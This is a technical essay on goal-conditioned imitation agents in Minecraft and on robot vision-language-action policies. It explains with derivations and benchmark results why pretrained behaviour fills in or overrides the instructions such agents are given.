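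The mistakes became less common with more training data. When asked to look up and punch a tree for wood, a version trained on less data often looked up and punched the air. A version trained on more data walked to a tree first and then looked up. The first version had copied the camera angle, which made sense only next to a tree.

In the tower case, by contrast, STEVE-1 sometimes gathered logs and then built a small tower after 60 million frames of training, even when its only goal was the tower clip. Lifshitz and colleagues think this happened because the tower in their clip was made of logs. The agent kept a detail that the user may not have cared about, but that detail was useful because it led the agent to collect material. The agent didn't treat logs as a requirement, since it also built towers from dirt when it had some.

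The agent ignored the kind of animal in one case and followed the kind of block in the other. Nothing in the clips or the training marked either detail as essential or incidental.

### GROOT learns its own goal space

STEVE-1 relies on MineCLIP to determine which clips are similar. *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead trained a video encoder and a policy together, so that the encoder would learn to keep whatever information helps the policy predict a player's actions. GROOT needs no text. The user supplies a reference video, which the encoder converts into goal embeddings.

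They chose whole videos because an outcome often doesn't reveal the method. A picture of a finished house, for example, doesn't show the order in which its parts were built. In their example of what the encoder should keep, a player with an axe stands in front of a tree and may either chop it or walk past. Predicting the next frames requires knowing both how the game works and which of the two the player intends to do, but only the player's intention has to go into the goal embedding.

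The training loss has two parts:

λ_BC Σ −log π(a_t | s_1, …, s_t, g) + λ_KL Σ KL( q(g | whole clip) ‖ p(g | clip so far) )

Here s_1 to s_t are the frames so far, g is the goal embedding, and the two λs set the weight of each part. The first part is behaviour cloning with a goal. The second is a *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the goal the encoder infers from the whole clip with the goal a second encoder predicts from the clip so far. This discourages the encoder from encoding every detail of the clip in g. With this term, GROOT collected twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood as without it. Both tasks require adapting to new terrain. The term made little difference to using a bow.

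Reference videos also let GROOT follow a method. Diamonds in Minecraft lie deep underground, so the agent has to dig down and then tunnel sideways at the right depth. Cai and colleagues gave GROOT a clip of each activity, and it found diamonds in four of 25 attempts. STEVE-1, also given clips, found none. This difference is weak evidence by itself, but GROOT also held its depth for long stretches, whereas STEVE-1 soon sank to the unbreakable layer at the bottom of the world.

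Cai and colleagues joined a clip of tree-chopping to one of hunting and gave the result to the agent GROOT as its instruction. GROOT gathered wood in a forest and killed animals on a plain, at about 60 per cent of the rate it achieved with a clip showing only one activity. The embedding fitted both activities, and the surroundings influenced which one the agent carried out.

The learned goal space has its own ambiguities. Some clips of chopping trees and harvesting crops are close together in it, probably because both are mostly repeated "attack" actions. Cai and colleagues admit that GROOT is "quite sensitive to the selection of reference videos", which they attribute to learning the goal space without human guidance. Two clips that look equivalent to a user may therefore produce different behaviour, and the user has to try several to find one that works.

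### Why many goal spaces fit the same recordings

The same team gave a more precise account of this problem a year later. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GROOT-2*, call it *latent space ambiguity*: many different goal spaces can achieve almost the same training loss. They distinguish them by the ratio

R = BC / (BC + KL)

where BC is the behaviour-cloning loss and KL is the divergence term. If the goal embedding contains more information, the policy predicts the recorded actions better, so BC falls, but KL rises. Three invented examples have the same total:

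| What the goal embedding does | BC | KL | Total | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determines nearly every movement | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Identifies the task | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Has no effect on the policy | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Near R = 0, the agent copies the movements in the clip and largely ignores its surroundings, which Cai and colleagues call mechanical imitation. At R = 1, known as *posterior collapse*, the policy ignores the goal and follows its behaviour prior. A useful goal space lies in between, but minimising the loss doesn't by itself lead to one.

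They illustrate mechanical imitation with a video of a player digging for diamonds. In another world, an agent that copies the player's path walks into lava, while an agent that has understood the aim goes around the lava and reaches the diamonds. The video shows both the path and the diamonds, and a person knows to disregard the path only because people dig to get diamonds.

GROOT-2 gets some of this knowledge from labels. For most of its recordings it learns as GROOT did. For the rest, which come with a sentence describing what the player did, the policy also learns to act on an embedding of the sentence, and an extra loss term pulls the video's embedding towards the sentence's:

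−β log e(z | video), with z drawn from e(z | sentence)

An encoder produces a distribution over goal embeddings. A sentence such as "hunt animals" doesn't mention the path or the camera movements. The embeddings of videos of many different hunts move towards the same region of the goal space, and the encoder learns to discard what differs between them. The vagueness of text helps here, because the details people leave out of a description are often ones they don't care about.

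In Minecraft, about 35 per cent of the recordings had labels. Cai and colleagues tested the agents on 100 tasks in eight groups, with these success rates in per cent:

| Tasks | VPT, no goal | STEVE-1, clip | GROOT, clip | GROOT-2, clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 11 | 15 | 18 | 37 |
| Hunt | 20 | 10 | 28 | 48 |
| Ride | 7 | 38 | 26 | 51 |
| Breed | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Craft | 4 | 6 | 15 | 27 |
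| Mine | 7 | 10 | 22 | 36 |
| Interact | 21 | 40 | 57 | 63 |
| Plant | 22 | 43 | 75 | 77 |

The effect of the labels is clearest in hunting, where GROOT repeated the attack action mechanically while GROOT-2 followed the animals as they moved. The gain was small for planting, where GROOT already did well.

Language Table, a simulated robot arm that pushes coloured blocks, is a cleaner test. GROOT succeeded in only 8 per cent of attempts because it copied the shape of the arm's path and ignored the colours and shapes of the blocks. GROOT-2 succeeded in 76 per cent with video goals when half its recordings had labels, but only 10 per cent when Cai and colleagues removed the loss on labelled data. Success with text goals rose from 10 to 65 per cent when the share of labelled recordings rose from zero to a quarter, but only from 82 to 83 per cent when the share rose from a half to four-fifths.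 The supervision is "weak" in that many recordings can go without labels, but a quarter of a large dataset is still a lot to label.

Labels also can't resolve a distinction they leave out. If every hunting clip is labelled "hunt animals", the labels still don't train the encoder to treat the cow as important. Even with labels, GROOT-2 scored about 6 points lower on Language Table with video than with text. Cai and colleagues suggest that some clips remained ambiguous, since a block moving to another block can also look like it is moving to a particular position.

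### Goal images from a different world

Another way to stop an agent copying irrelevant scenery is to make the scenery useless during training. Hindsight relabelling takes the goal from the same recording as the actions, so the goal usually shows the same landscape. The policy can learn to make its screen look like the goal, which works in training even if the policy hasn't recognised the target.

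Seo and Yoon found this behaviour in ROCKET-2, an earlier agent that takes a goal image with the target marked in it. They deliberately gave it an image of diamond ore taken from far away. ROCKET-2 found the ore and approached it, then backed away until its view resembled the image, and never mined it. The mark identified the target object, but training had still rewarded the agent for matching the view.

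For their own agent, Attacca, they paired each demonstration with an image of the same kind of target from a different world. A demonstration of somebody mining diamonds might come with a picture of diamond ore in another landscape. The background then gives no help in predicting the player's actions, and the appearance of the target does. The two agents succeeded at these rates over 100 attempts with each kind of image:

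| Goal image | ROCKET-2 | Attacca |
|---|---|---|
| Same world, close to the target | 75% | 89% |
| Same world, far from the target | 24% | 89% |
| Different world | 30% | 81% |

ROCKET-2 did well only when reproducing the picture would also bring it within reach of the target. Seo and Yoon had trained it further on the same demonstrations, so a lack of suitable data doesn't explain the gap. But Attacca also learns to predict where the target is on the screen and whether it should be searching, approaching or interacting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goal images. A simpler version suggests that these added predictions don't explain the whole gap. It trained on the different-world images and learned to locate targets, but didn't use the predicted location or stage to choose actions. It still completed a three-stage task involving a log, diamonds and a crafting table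 in 50 per cent of attempts, compared with 8 per cent for ROCKET-2 and 54 per cent for the full agent.

Attacca's user has to specify whether to mine, hunt or place something through a separate input, because the image leaves this out. The image also can't specify a quantity, so when a task required three diamond ores, a scripted controller kept the goal in place until the agent had mined all three.

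## Why does pretrained behaviour decide what the goal leaves open?

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a policy trained on hindsight-relabelled recordings gives an action depends on how often players took that action regardless of the goal and how well it fits the goal. If two actions fit the goal equally well, the policy gives a higher probability to the one players took more often. The same formula shows which remedies can work.

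### Deriving the formula

Let s be everything the policy has seen so far, a an action and g the goal embedding. Hindsight relabelling, which treats what a player later reached as the player's goal, turns the recordings into a long list of triples (s, a, g). Training minimises the sum of −log π(a | s, g) over this list. As in ordinary behaviour cloning, the sum is lowest when the policy matches the frequencies in the data:

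π(a | s, g) = p(a | s, g)

The right-hand side is the share of players who took action a, among those who were in situation s and whose recording has the label g. Bayes' rule rewrites it as

p(a | s, g) = p(a | s) · p(g | s, a) / p(g | s)

The factor p(a | s) is how often players in situation s took action a, whatever they went on to reach. A policy cloned from the same recordings without goals would learn exactly these frequencies, so this factor is the behaviour prior. Writing it as β(a | s) gives

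π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · p(g | s, a) / p(g | s)

The term p(g | s, a) is the chance that a moment gets the label g when the player in situation s takes action a. It measures the action's *fit* with the goal. The denominator p(g | s) is the average fit of all the actions, weighted by how often players took them. An action that fits better than average becomes more likely than it was under β, and one that fits worse becomes less likely.

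Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes the denominator:

π(a₁ | s, g) / π(a₂ | s, g) = [β(a₁ | s) / β(a₂ | s)] × [p(g | s, a₁) / p(g | s, a₂)]

If the two actions fit equally well, the last ratio is 1 and the odds between them equal those in β. The user's wishes enter the formula only through g, so a preference that g doesn't capture has no effect on the odds.

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) derives this result for any method that clones behaviour from relabelled outcomes. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for goals. Both papers equate the fit with a *Q-value*, reinforcement learning's standard measure of how well things will turn out after an action. This Q-value assumes that whoever takes the action then acts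 as the players in the data did.

### A worked example

Suppose the goal is "chop a tree" and the agent can chop by hand, craft an axe first or wander off. The numbers are invented, and each option stands for a whole course of action:

| Option | Prior β | Fit | Prior × fit | Probability given the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chop by hand | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.78 |
| Craft an axe first | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.16 |
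| Wander | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.192, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The goal reduces wandering from 40 per cent to 6 per cent. But it makes chopping by hand and crafting an axe each about 1.6 times as likely, so the agent still chops by hand five times as often as it crafts an axe, just as the players did. A user who had an axe in mind therefore gets one about one time in six.

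### Sampling what players did, rather than maximising success

The policy in this example wanders 6 per cent of the time because some of the players who ended up at a tree had wandered there. A policy that maximised the chance of reaching the goal would never wander. Both ways of chopping would give it the same chance of reaching the goal, so it would need another rule to choose between them.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that cloning from relabelled outcomes doesn't always maximise success. They split the method into two steps. The first pools all the recordings, regardless of what each player was trying to do, to produce β. The second reweights β by the fit. Reweighting never makes the policy worse at the goal than β, but pooling can make β worse than the players who were pursuing that goal, because it mixes their recordings with those of people doing something else. In their example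 with two tasks, the final policies did about 13 per cent worse than the ones that had generated the data. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, since the policy already matches the frequencies in the data.

Luck causes a similar problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 1 half the time but averages -2.5. Suppose the recorded players chose these actions equally often. If the goal is "receive 1", the matching recordings include the gamblers who won but not those who lost. A policy cloned from them gambles a third of the time and averages -0.17, although the safe action would always give it 1. STEVE-1, which Paster and McIlraith later worked on, learns in the same way, but Minecraft is fairly predictable over a few seconds, so luck probably matters less there.

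A cloned policy can also avoid a good plan because the players it imitates seldom completed it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game in which an agent plays three cards, each a diamond or a heart. The best plan is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose.

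Suppose the recorded players chose at random. Only a quarter of those who started with a diamond played two more, so a first diamond has a fit of 1/4. A first heart has a fit of 1/2. The cloned policy therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. When it does start with a diamond, it always plays two more, because those are the only sequences starting with a diamond that have the label "won". The policy's first choice is based on how random players would finish the game, even though the policy itself would finish much better.

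*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) describes the general problem as a mismatch between how the cloned policy chooses actions and how a good agent would. The policy favours actions that would lead to the goal if players' habits determined the later steps, whereas a good agent would account for its own control over those steps. The policy therefore undervalues an option that leads to the goal only after several unusual steps. Crafting an axe could be such an option if many players who open the crafting menu make something else.

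### What guidance changes

To keep STEVE-1 from falling back on its default behaviour, Lifshitz and colleagues used classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had developed for image generators as a way to trade variety for quality. During fine-tuning, Lifshitz and colleagues removed the goal embedding 10 per cent of the time, so one network learned to predict actions both with and without a goal. When STEVE-1 plays, it makes both predictions at every step and combines their *logits*, the scores that a network converts into probabilities:

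guided logits = (1 + λ) · (logits with the goal) − λ · (logits without it)

The number λ sets the strength of the guidance, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary policy. Logits are the logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so the guided policy is

π_λ(a | s, g) ∝ π(a | s, g)^(1+λ) / β(a | s)^λ

where ∝ means "proportional to". Substituting the earlier formula for π(a | s, g) puts β^(1+λ) in the numerator. Dividing by β^λ leaves a single β:

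π_λ(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s) · [p(g | s, a) / p(g | s)]^(1+λ)

Guidance therefore raises the fit to a higher power and leaves the prior as it was. In the tree example it has this effect:

| Option | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Very large λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chop by hand | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Craft an axe first | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Wander | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Wandering nearly disappears at λ = 1. The odds of chopping by hand rather than crafting an axe stay at 5 to 1 however large λ gets, because the two fits are equal and stay equal when raised to any power.

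Overriding responds very differently. Take a request for a wooden pickaxe in a situation where players nearly always make a stone one. Suppose the prior is 0.95 for stone and 0.05 for wood, and making the wooden one fits the goal five times as well. The odds in favour of wood are then (0.05 / 0.95) × 5^(1+λ):

| λ | Probability of the wooden pickaxe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 87% |

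Without guidance, the agent usually makes the stone pickaxe, even though the goal favours the wooden one. With guidance at λ = 2, it usually makes the wooden one, as the user asked. Guidance amplifies differences in how well each option fits the goal, so it can stop pretrained behaviour from overriding what the goal favours. When the goal leaves a choice open, the options fit equally well, so guidance has no effect and pretrained behaviour still determines the choice.

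A more detailed request can create that difference. Suppose the user types "chop a tree with an axe" and the fit of chopping by hand drops from 0.30 to 0.03. The probability of crafting an axe then rises from 16 to 53 per cent without guidance, and to 92 per cent with λ = 1. But if the encoder loses the words "with an axe", the two fits stay equal and guidance doesn't change the choice.

Lowering the *temperature*, another common way to make a model more decisive, also affects ties. It raises each probability to a power and rescales the results, which amplifies the prior as well as the fit. In the tree example, squaring the probabilities changes them from 0.78, 0.16 and 0.06 to 0.96, 0.04 and 0.01. The agent then chops by hand 25 times as often as it crafts an axe, so a lower temperature strengthens the pretrained bias toward chopping by hand.

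### Guidance in STEVE-1

With the guidance scale λ tuned for each task, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt, 15 times as much wood and 23 times as many seeds as it did without guidance (λ = 0), and it travelled 1.7 times as far. Performance on wood and dirt peaked at a λ of about 5 to 7 and declined at higher values.

The formula would predict the smaller gain in distance, because running around is already close to VPT's default behaviour and guidance had less to correct. However, the item counts don't record how STEVE-1 obtained the wood, so they can't confirm that guidance doesn't affect the choice between behaviours that fit the goal equally well. A direct test would count how often the agent used an axe at different values of λ.

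STEVE-1 may need such a high λ because one keypress rarely changes the chance of reaching a goal by much. Suppose players step towards a tree as often as away from it, and stepping towards it makes the goal 1.2 times as likely as stepping away does. The agent then steps towards the tree 55 per cent of the time without guidance and 78 per cent of the time with λ = 6.

Small preferences like these can add up over many steps. Karwowski and Douglas show that when actions have fully predictable effects, choosing each action according to the goal reproduces the recorded routes to the goal in their original proportions. Their result assumes exact probabilities and a fixed end point, whereas STEVE-1 has only learned estimates and does not receive the number of steps remaining.

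Guidance also helped when Frans and colleagues tested it on 24 simulated navigation, manipulation and puzzle tasks, with a setting equivalent to λ = 2. The success rate rose from 4 to 30 per cent in the largest point maze and from 13 to 37 per cent in a cube-moving task. It fell slightly on a few tasks and stayed at zero on the hardest puzzle. Robot policies use the same technique, though *Habilis-β* (2026) warns that strong guidance can make a robot's movements too aggressive.

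### Errors and near-ties

The derivation assumes that the network has learned every probability exactly, but guidance magnifies any errors. With λ = 6, the policy takes the probability it predicts for an action given the goal and raises it to the seventh power. If that prediction is 10 per cent too high, and the prediction without a goal is correct, the action gets almost twice the weight it should, since 1.1⁷ is about 1.95. Errors are likely to be largest for rare actions, which have few examples in the data. Magnified errors probably help to explain why STEVE-1 gets worse when λ is too high. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for simple models that resemble image generators. If such a model has any error, strong enough guidance makes it produce samples unlike anything in the data.

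Guidance also magnifies differences in fit, including ones the user doesn't care about, and two options rarely fit exactly equally well. For example, STEVE-1's training goals lie at most ten seconds ahead, and a player who stops to craft an axe may take longer than that to reach the tree. The label "chop a tree" would then follow axe-crafting less often. If this halved the fit of crafting an axe, the odds in favour of chopping by hand would be 10 to 1 without guidance and 640 to 1 with λ = 6. Guidance can therefore change how the agent fills in a detail, but it favours the option with the better fit in the data, which here is the faster one.

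Image generators provide indirect evidence of this. When a prompt doesn't specify a person's gender, the generator has to choose one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, prove that the target distribution of guidance has the same ratio of men to women at every guidance strength, provided the fit with the prompt has the same distribution in both groups. This is the same as the 5-to-1 result, but for groups of images instead of single actions. In the real models they tested, the condition didn't hold, and stronger guidance tended to increase the majority group's share. They reduced this shift by adjusting the model's prediction without the prompt.

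### One action at a time

Guidance adjusts the probability of each action separately, whereas a user usually cares about the whole course of action. *PrefPI* (2026), which applies guidance to robot policies, describes the formula for whole trajectories as an idealisation for this reason. The difference can be large, as the card game shows. The table gives the probability that the agent starts with a diamond, the better choice, when the fit is raised to a given power:

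| Power | Applied to each card | Applied to whole sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 11% | 67% |

When guidance is applied to each card, the diamond has a fit of 1/4 and the heart has a fit of 1/2. Raising these to a higher power widens the gap, which pushes the agent further towards the heart, the worse opening. When guidance is applied to whole sequences, three diamonds have a fit of 1, which stays at 1 when raised to any power, while each sequence that starts with a heart has a fit of 1/2, which shrinks. The same adjustment then pushes the agent towards the diamond, the better opening.

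Retraining can adjust whole sequences. Karwowski and Douglas consider a policy that repeatedly acts towards a goal and learns from its own actions. They prove that when actions have predictable effects, n rounds of this have the same result as raising the fit of whole sequences to the power n. Eysenbach and colleagues found that repeated relabelling and cloning can make a policy worse. This does not contradict the proof, because their procedure pools behaviour from several goals in every round, while Karwowski and Douglas retrain for a single goal. STEVE-1 was trained with neither procedure, since it did not learn from its own attempts at goals.

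Retraining for a single goal wouldn't stop pretrained behaviour from filling in what the goal leaves open either. Two sequences that fit the goal equally well keep their original odds relative to each other at every power, so the agent would get better at reaching trees but no more likely to choose the method the user prefers.

In language models, too, adjusting each step differs from adjusting the whole sequence. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature one token at a time is not equivalent to sharpening the distribution over complete answers. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with the less promising token have a total probability of 31 per cent under the first method and 21 per cent under the second.

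Image generators build a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and guidance acts on each step. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the finished images don't follow the distribution that the guidance formula describes. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) find in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that the images partly concentrate around a single typical result. The formula is more accurate for a single action in STEVE-1, because the policy computes the guided probabilities directly, but that accuracy isn't guaranteed over a whole minute of play.

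### Whose habits are in the prior?

In the formula, β is the behaviour in the recordings used to fine-tune the policy. For STEVE-1, these recordings came from both contractors and VPT agents. Lifshitz and colleagues used five versions of VPT, two of which had been trained with reinforcement learning, so some of the habits in β come from what earned reward rather than from what people chose to do.

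VPT's original behaviour probably also persists in situations that the fine-tuning recordings rarely cover. In other situations, the "no goal" prediction used for guidance may differ from what VPT would do, because the fine-tuned network produces that prediction.

The prior also depends on what the agent has just done, because s includes the recent past. Douglas and colleagues describe how this can mislead a cloned policy, using the example of a trader who buys a stock only when private information suggests it will rise. A model that copies the trades without that information learns that buying leads to profit, and then treats its own random purchase as a sign that the price will rise.

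Something similar could happen in Minecraft. The contractors knew which task they had been given, but the policy gets only their screens as input and has to infer the task from what they did. If STEVE-1 happens to craft an axe before chopping a tree, its recent history looks like that of a contractor working towards a diamond pickaxe. It may then craft other tools that the user never asked for.

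## When does pretrained behaviour override what the instruction does say?

Pretrained behaviour is most likely to override an instruction when the situation alone was enough to predict what people did in the recordings. The policy could then imitate them well without using the instruction. A later request for something else in the same situation may have little effect, even if the agent has the skill to carry it out.

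### Steering VPT with captions

Baker and colleagues encountered this when they added text to VPT. They cut the captioned part of their web video, about 17,000 hours, into 30-second chunks. Every frame in a chunk got the same text, which combined the chunk's captions with the lines just before and after it. OpenAI's embedding service converted each text into 4,096 numbers. The researchers passed these through a small network and added the output to VPT's features for each frame, much as STEVE-1 later did with video embeddings.

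Baker and colleagues then ran 1,000 five-minute episodes for each of seven instructions. The agent travelled farther when told "I'm going to explore" or "I'm going to find water". It collected more seeds, wood or dirt when told to collect that item. But the researchers couldn't steer it to gather flowers or hunt, and after watching videos of its play, they weren't convinced that "I'm going to make a house" led to more building.

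Baker and colleagues also opened the crafting window, gave the agent various materials and asked for a particular item, such as a wooden axe. The request had no significant effect on what the agent made. When asked for a wooden pickaxe, it often made a stone one if it had the materials. They weren't surprised, because players early in the game follow a fairly consistent path towards better tools, so their materials largely predict what they will craft next.

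Some of these failures may reflect a lack of skill rather than pretrained behaviour overriding the instruction, since hunting is difficult and basic VPT doesn't build houses. The pickaxe is a clearer case of overriding, unless the encoder lost the word "wooden".

Still, the results fit a pattern in which a caption helps less to predict what players do next when the situation already makes one action likely. A player standing on grass near some trees might dig, chop wood or collect seeds, so a caption helps. When players have a crafting window open and certain materials in hand, most do the same thing, so the caption adds little.

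### How much an instruction can teach

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) make this argument precise for robots. Let v be what the robot sees, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The *entropy* H(ℓ | v) is the average uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing v. It is zero if the scene determines the instruction, and 1 bit if two instructions are equally likely.

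The *mutual information* I(ℓ; a | v) measures how much the instruction helps to predict the action once v is known. It also equals the amount the action reveals about the instruction, which gives

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative, so an action can't remove more uncertainty about the instruction than there was to begin with.

Suppose a robot learns from 200 recordings made in one kitchen, which contains a drawer and a mug. In every recording somebody opens the drawer, and every label is "open the drawer". The argument then runs as follows:

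1. Anyone who sees this kitchen knows the label, so H(ℓ | v) = 0.
2. The bound makes I(ℓ; a | v) zero too, so the instruction doesn't help to predict the movements.
3. The lowest loss that behaviour cloning can reach is H(a | v) without the instruction and H(a | v, ℓ) with it. The difference between them is I(ℓ; a | v), so a policy that ignores the instruction can fit the recordings equally well.
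4. A user says "pick up the mug". A policy that has learned to open the drawer whenever it sees this kitchen opens the drawer.

The Bayesian formula for the behaviour prior is undefined in the last step because it divides by how often the goal occurred in that situation, which is zero. The robot's behaviour then depends on how its network generalises.

If two of the 200 recordings showed somebody picking up the mug, H(ℓ | v) would be about 0.08 bits, so a model that ignored the instruction would still predict the actions almost as well. An even split would raise it to 1 bit, but only at the start of each recording, because the image reveals the task once the arm is moving towards the mug. Xu and colleagues assume that most frames in robot datasets reveal the instruction, either through movement like this or through the objects in view.

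The bound shows only that these recordings don't push the policy to use the instruction. Lian and colleagues go too far when they say it prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene already provides. A robot might learn what "mug" means in other kitchens, or from the images and text its network saw before any robot training, and apply it here. If the policy does ignore the instruction, GROOT-2 calls the result posterior collapse.

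### Robots without instructions

The best evidence comes from *vision-language-action models*, which are robot policies built on a pretrained vision-language model. They turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Unlike STEVE-1, which receives the instruction as one goal vector, they receive it as a series of tokens that the network can use separately. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) traced the effects of altered instructions through two such models and found them concentrated in different layers in each, so the instruction does not have its effect at a single point.

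The bound applies to both designs because it doesn't depend on the form of the instruction. Compressing a sentence into one vector can only lose information, so the problem should be at least as bad for an agent with a goal embedding. The robot results also rule out one alternative explanation for the wooden pickaxe. If a robot reaches for the wrong object, the cause can't be an encoder compressing the whole sentence into a single vector, although the network may still lose a word later.

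To find out how much the scene gives away, Lian and colleagues trained a robot policy with the instructions hidden. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated household tasks, it succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same model with instructions. They repeated the test on the four parts of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm:

| Part of LIBERO | With instructions | Without instructions |
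|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In Spatial, Object and Long, each scene has only one task. Goal uses the same scene for ten tasks, so a policy that can't tell which one the user wants should succeed about a tenth of the time, as this one did. A high score on the other three parts is therefore weak evidence that a robot follows instructions.

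In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead tested policies that had been trained with instructions, removing the instructions only at run time. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1 to 69.1 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9 to 51.7 per cent for π0.5 and from 94.2 to 18.5 per cent for π0. These policies learned from the same predictable scenes but depended on the instruction to very different degrees, which supports the weaker reading of the bound. Part of each drop may have occurred because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input, rather than because information was missing.

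Fang and colleagues mapped where π0.5 closed its gripper across 50 trials. With no instruction, the model still mostly reached for the object used in that scene's training task. The user had specified nothing, so the behaviour prior filled in the whole task.

### Asking for something else in a familiar scene

To test overriding, Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's scenes but changes the instructions. Its 50 tasks are all feasible, but training rarely or never paired them with those scenes. Some name an object that had only been part of the background, and others name an object that the robot never saw in its LIBERO training. The table shows how often each policy touched the object in the instruction and the habitual one from the training task, and how often it completed each task:

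| Policy | Touched named object | Touched habitual object | Completed requested task | Completed habitual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0.5 completed the uninstructed task more than four times as often as the instructed one. The two rates can add up to more than 100 per cent on some groups of tasks because a robot can touch both objects in one trial.

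Lack of skill explains only part of this. When Fang and colleagues removed the habitual object from the Spatial scenes and kept the same instructions, π0.5 touched the named object in 68.5 per cent of trials, up from 39.3 per cent, and completed the task in 54.4 per cent, up from 24.4 per cent. This suggests that the model could already do many of these tasks. A less cluttered scene may also be easier, so the comparison could slightly overstate the effect of habit.

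The problem also occurs on real robots. Fang and colleagues gave the π0.5 model 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, but only one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The robot then took the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when asked for the left one, and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right one. When the objects were different soft drinks, the same imbalance caused only one wrong choice in 20 requests, perhaps because the model had already learned the drinks' names.

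In another test, the robot had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When asked to put the banana on first, it often began with the apple, overriding the instruction. When asked to put only the apple on the tray, it often added the banana too. Fang and colleagues count this as the same kind of failure, but I think it is closer to filling in, because the instruction left open what to do after the apple and the robot continued as in the demonstrations.

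### When the words trigger the habit

Pretrained behaviour can override an instruction even when the robot uses that instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six robot policies and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test they asked for a different object in a familiar scene. Three policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the place the scene's original task required. π0, its variant π0-FAST and usually π0.5 used the new object's name, but went to where that object had been in its own training scenes, even though it was now somewhere else.

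The same bound explains this, with sight and language swapping roles. If x is the object's location, then I(x; a | ℓ) ≤ H(x | ℓ). When the soup is always in the same place during training, its name predicts its location, so looking for it adds no information. STEVE-1's confusion of "the cow" with "the nearest animal" may have a similar cause.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether π0.5 had failed to find the moved object or had found it and gone elsewhere. In this model the instruction can reach the action in two ways. The features for each part of the image can take in the object's name, which helps to locate it, and the part of the network that generates movements can also use the instruction directly. They blocked each route in 200 trials with a moved object:

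| Change to π0.5 | Trials in which it reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Image features can't use the instruction | 0 |
| Movement generator can't use the instruction directly | 64 |

So π0.5 was using its visual input, but the remembered location often overrode it. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of successful reaches, and the robot still reached objects in their usual places in 199 of 200 trials. Neither change helped π0. Its attention to the object's name didn't follow the object when it moved, which suggests that π0 had lost the information rather than overridden it. The two models' failures look much the same from the outside, so telling their causes apart requires examining the models' internals.

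### Training the policy to use the instruction

LangForce, the method that Lian and colleagues developed, trains two branches of one network. It adds 64 learned tokens, called queries, and the movement generator receives only what these queries have collected. In one branch the queries come before the instruction, so they have access only to the image and learn what people usually do in that scene. In the other they come after it and can use both. An added training term is meant to reward

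log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

This score is large when the action makes the instruction easier to guess than the scene alone does. Opening the drawer in the one-drawer kitchen would score zero, because the scene alone is enough to guess the instruction. After training, the robot uses only the branch that receives the instruction, so the method adds no computation at run time.

On SimplerEnv, a simulated test whose scenes look different from the training data, success rose from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent. It reached 57.5 per cent with the queries alone and 61.3 per cent with the two branches but without the added term. With a real arm and four kinds of vegetable, the number of successful trials rose from 71 to 97 out of 120.

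The added term helps, but it isn't clear that it works for the reason given. Lian and colleagues compute it from the image-only branch, where the queries stand in for the action. Those queries never receive the instruction, so they can't contain information about it that the image lacks. The term may help by shaping the features in some other way.

Another approach is to teach the robot to move before giving it instructions. Xu and colleagues (2025) train a policy on images and actions, freeze it, and add new layers that take the instruction. They reason that the frozen part has already learned whatever can be predicted from the scene, so the new layers can reduce the loss further only by using the instruction. By the same reasoning, the new layers would have nothing to learn from the kitchen with a single task, because the instruction adds no information there.

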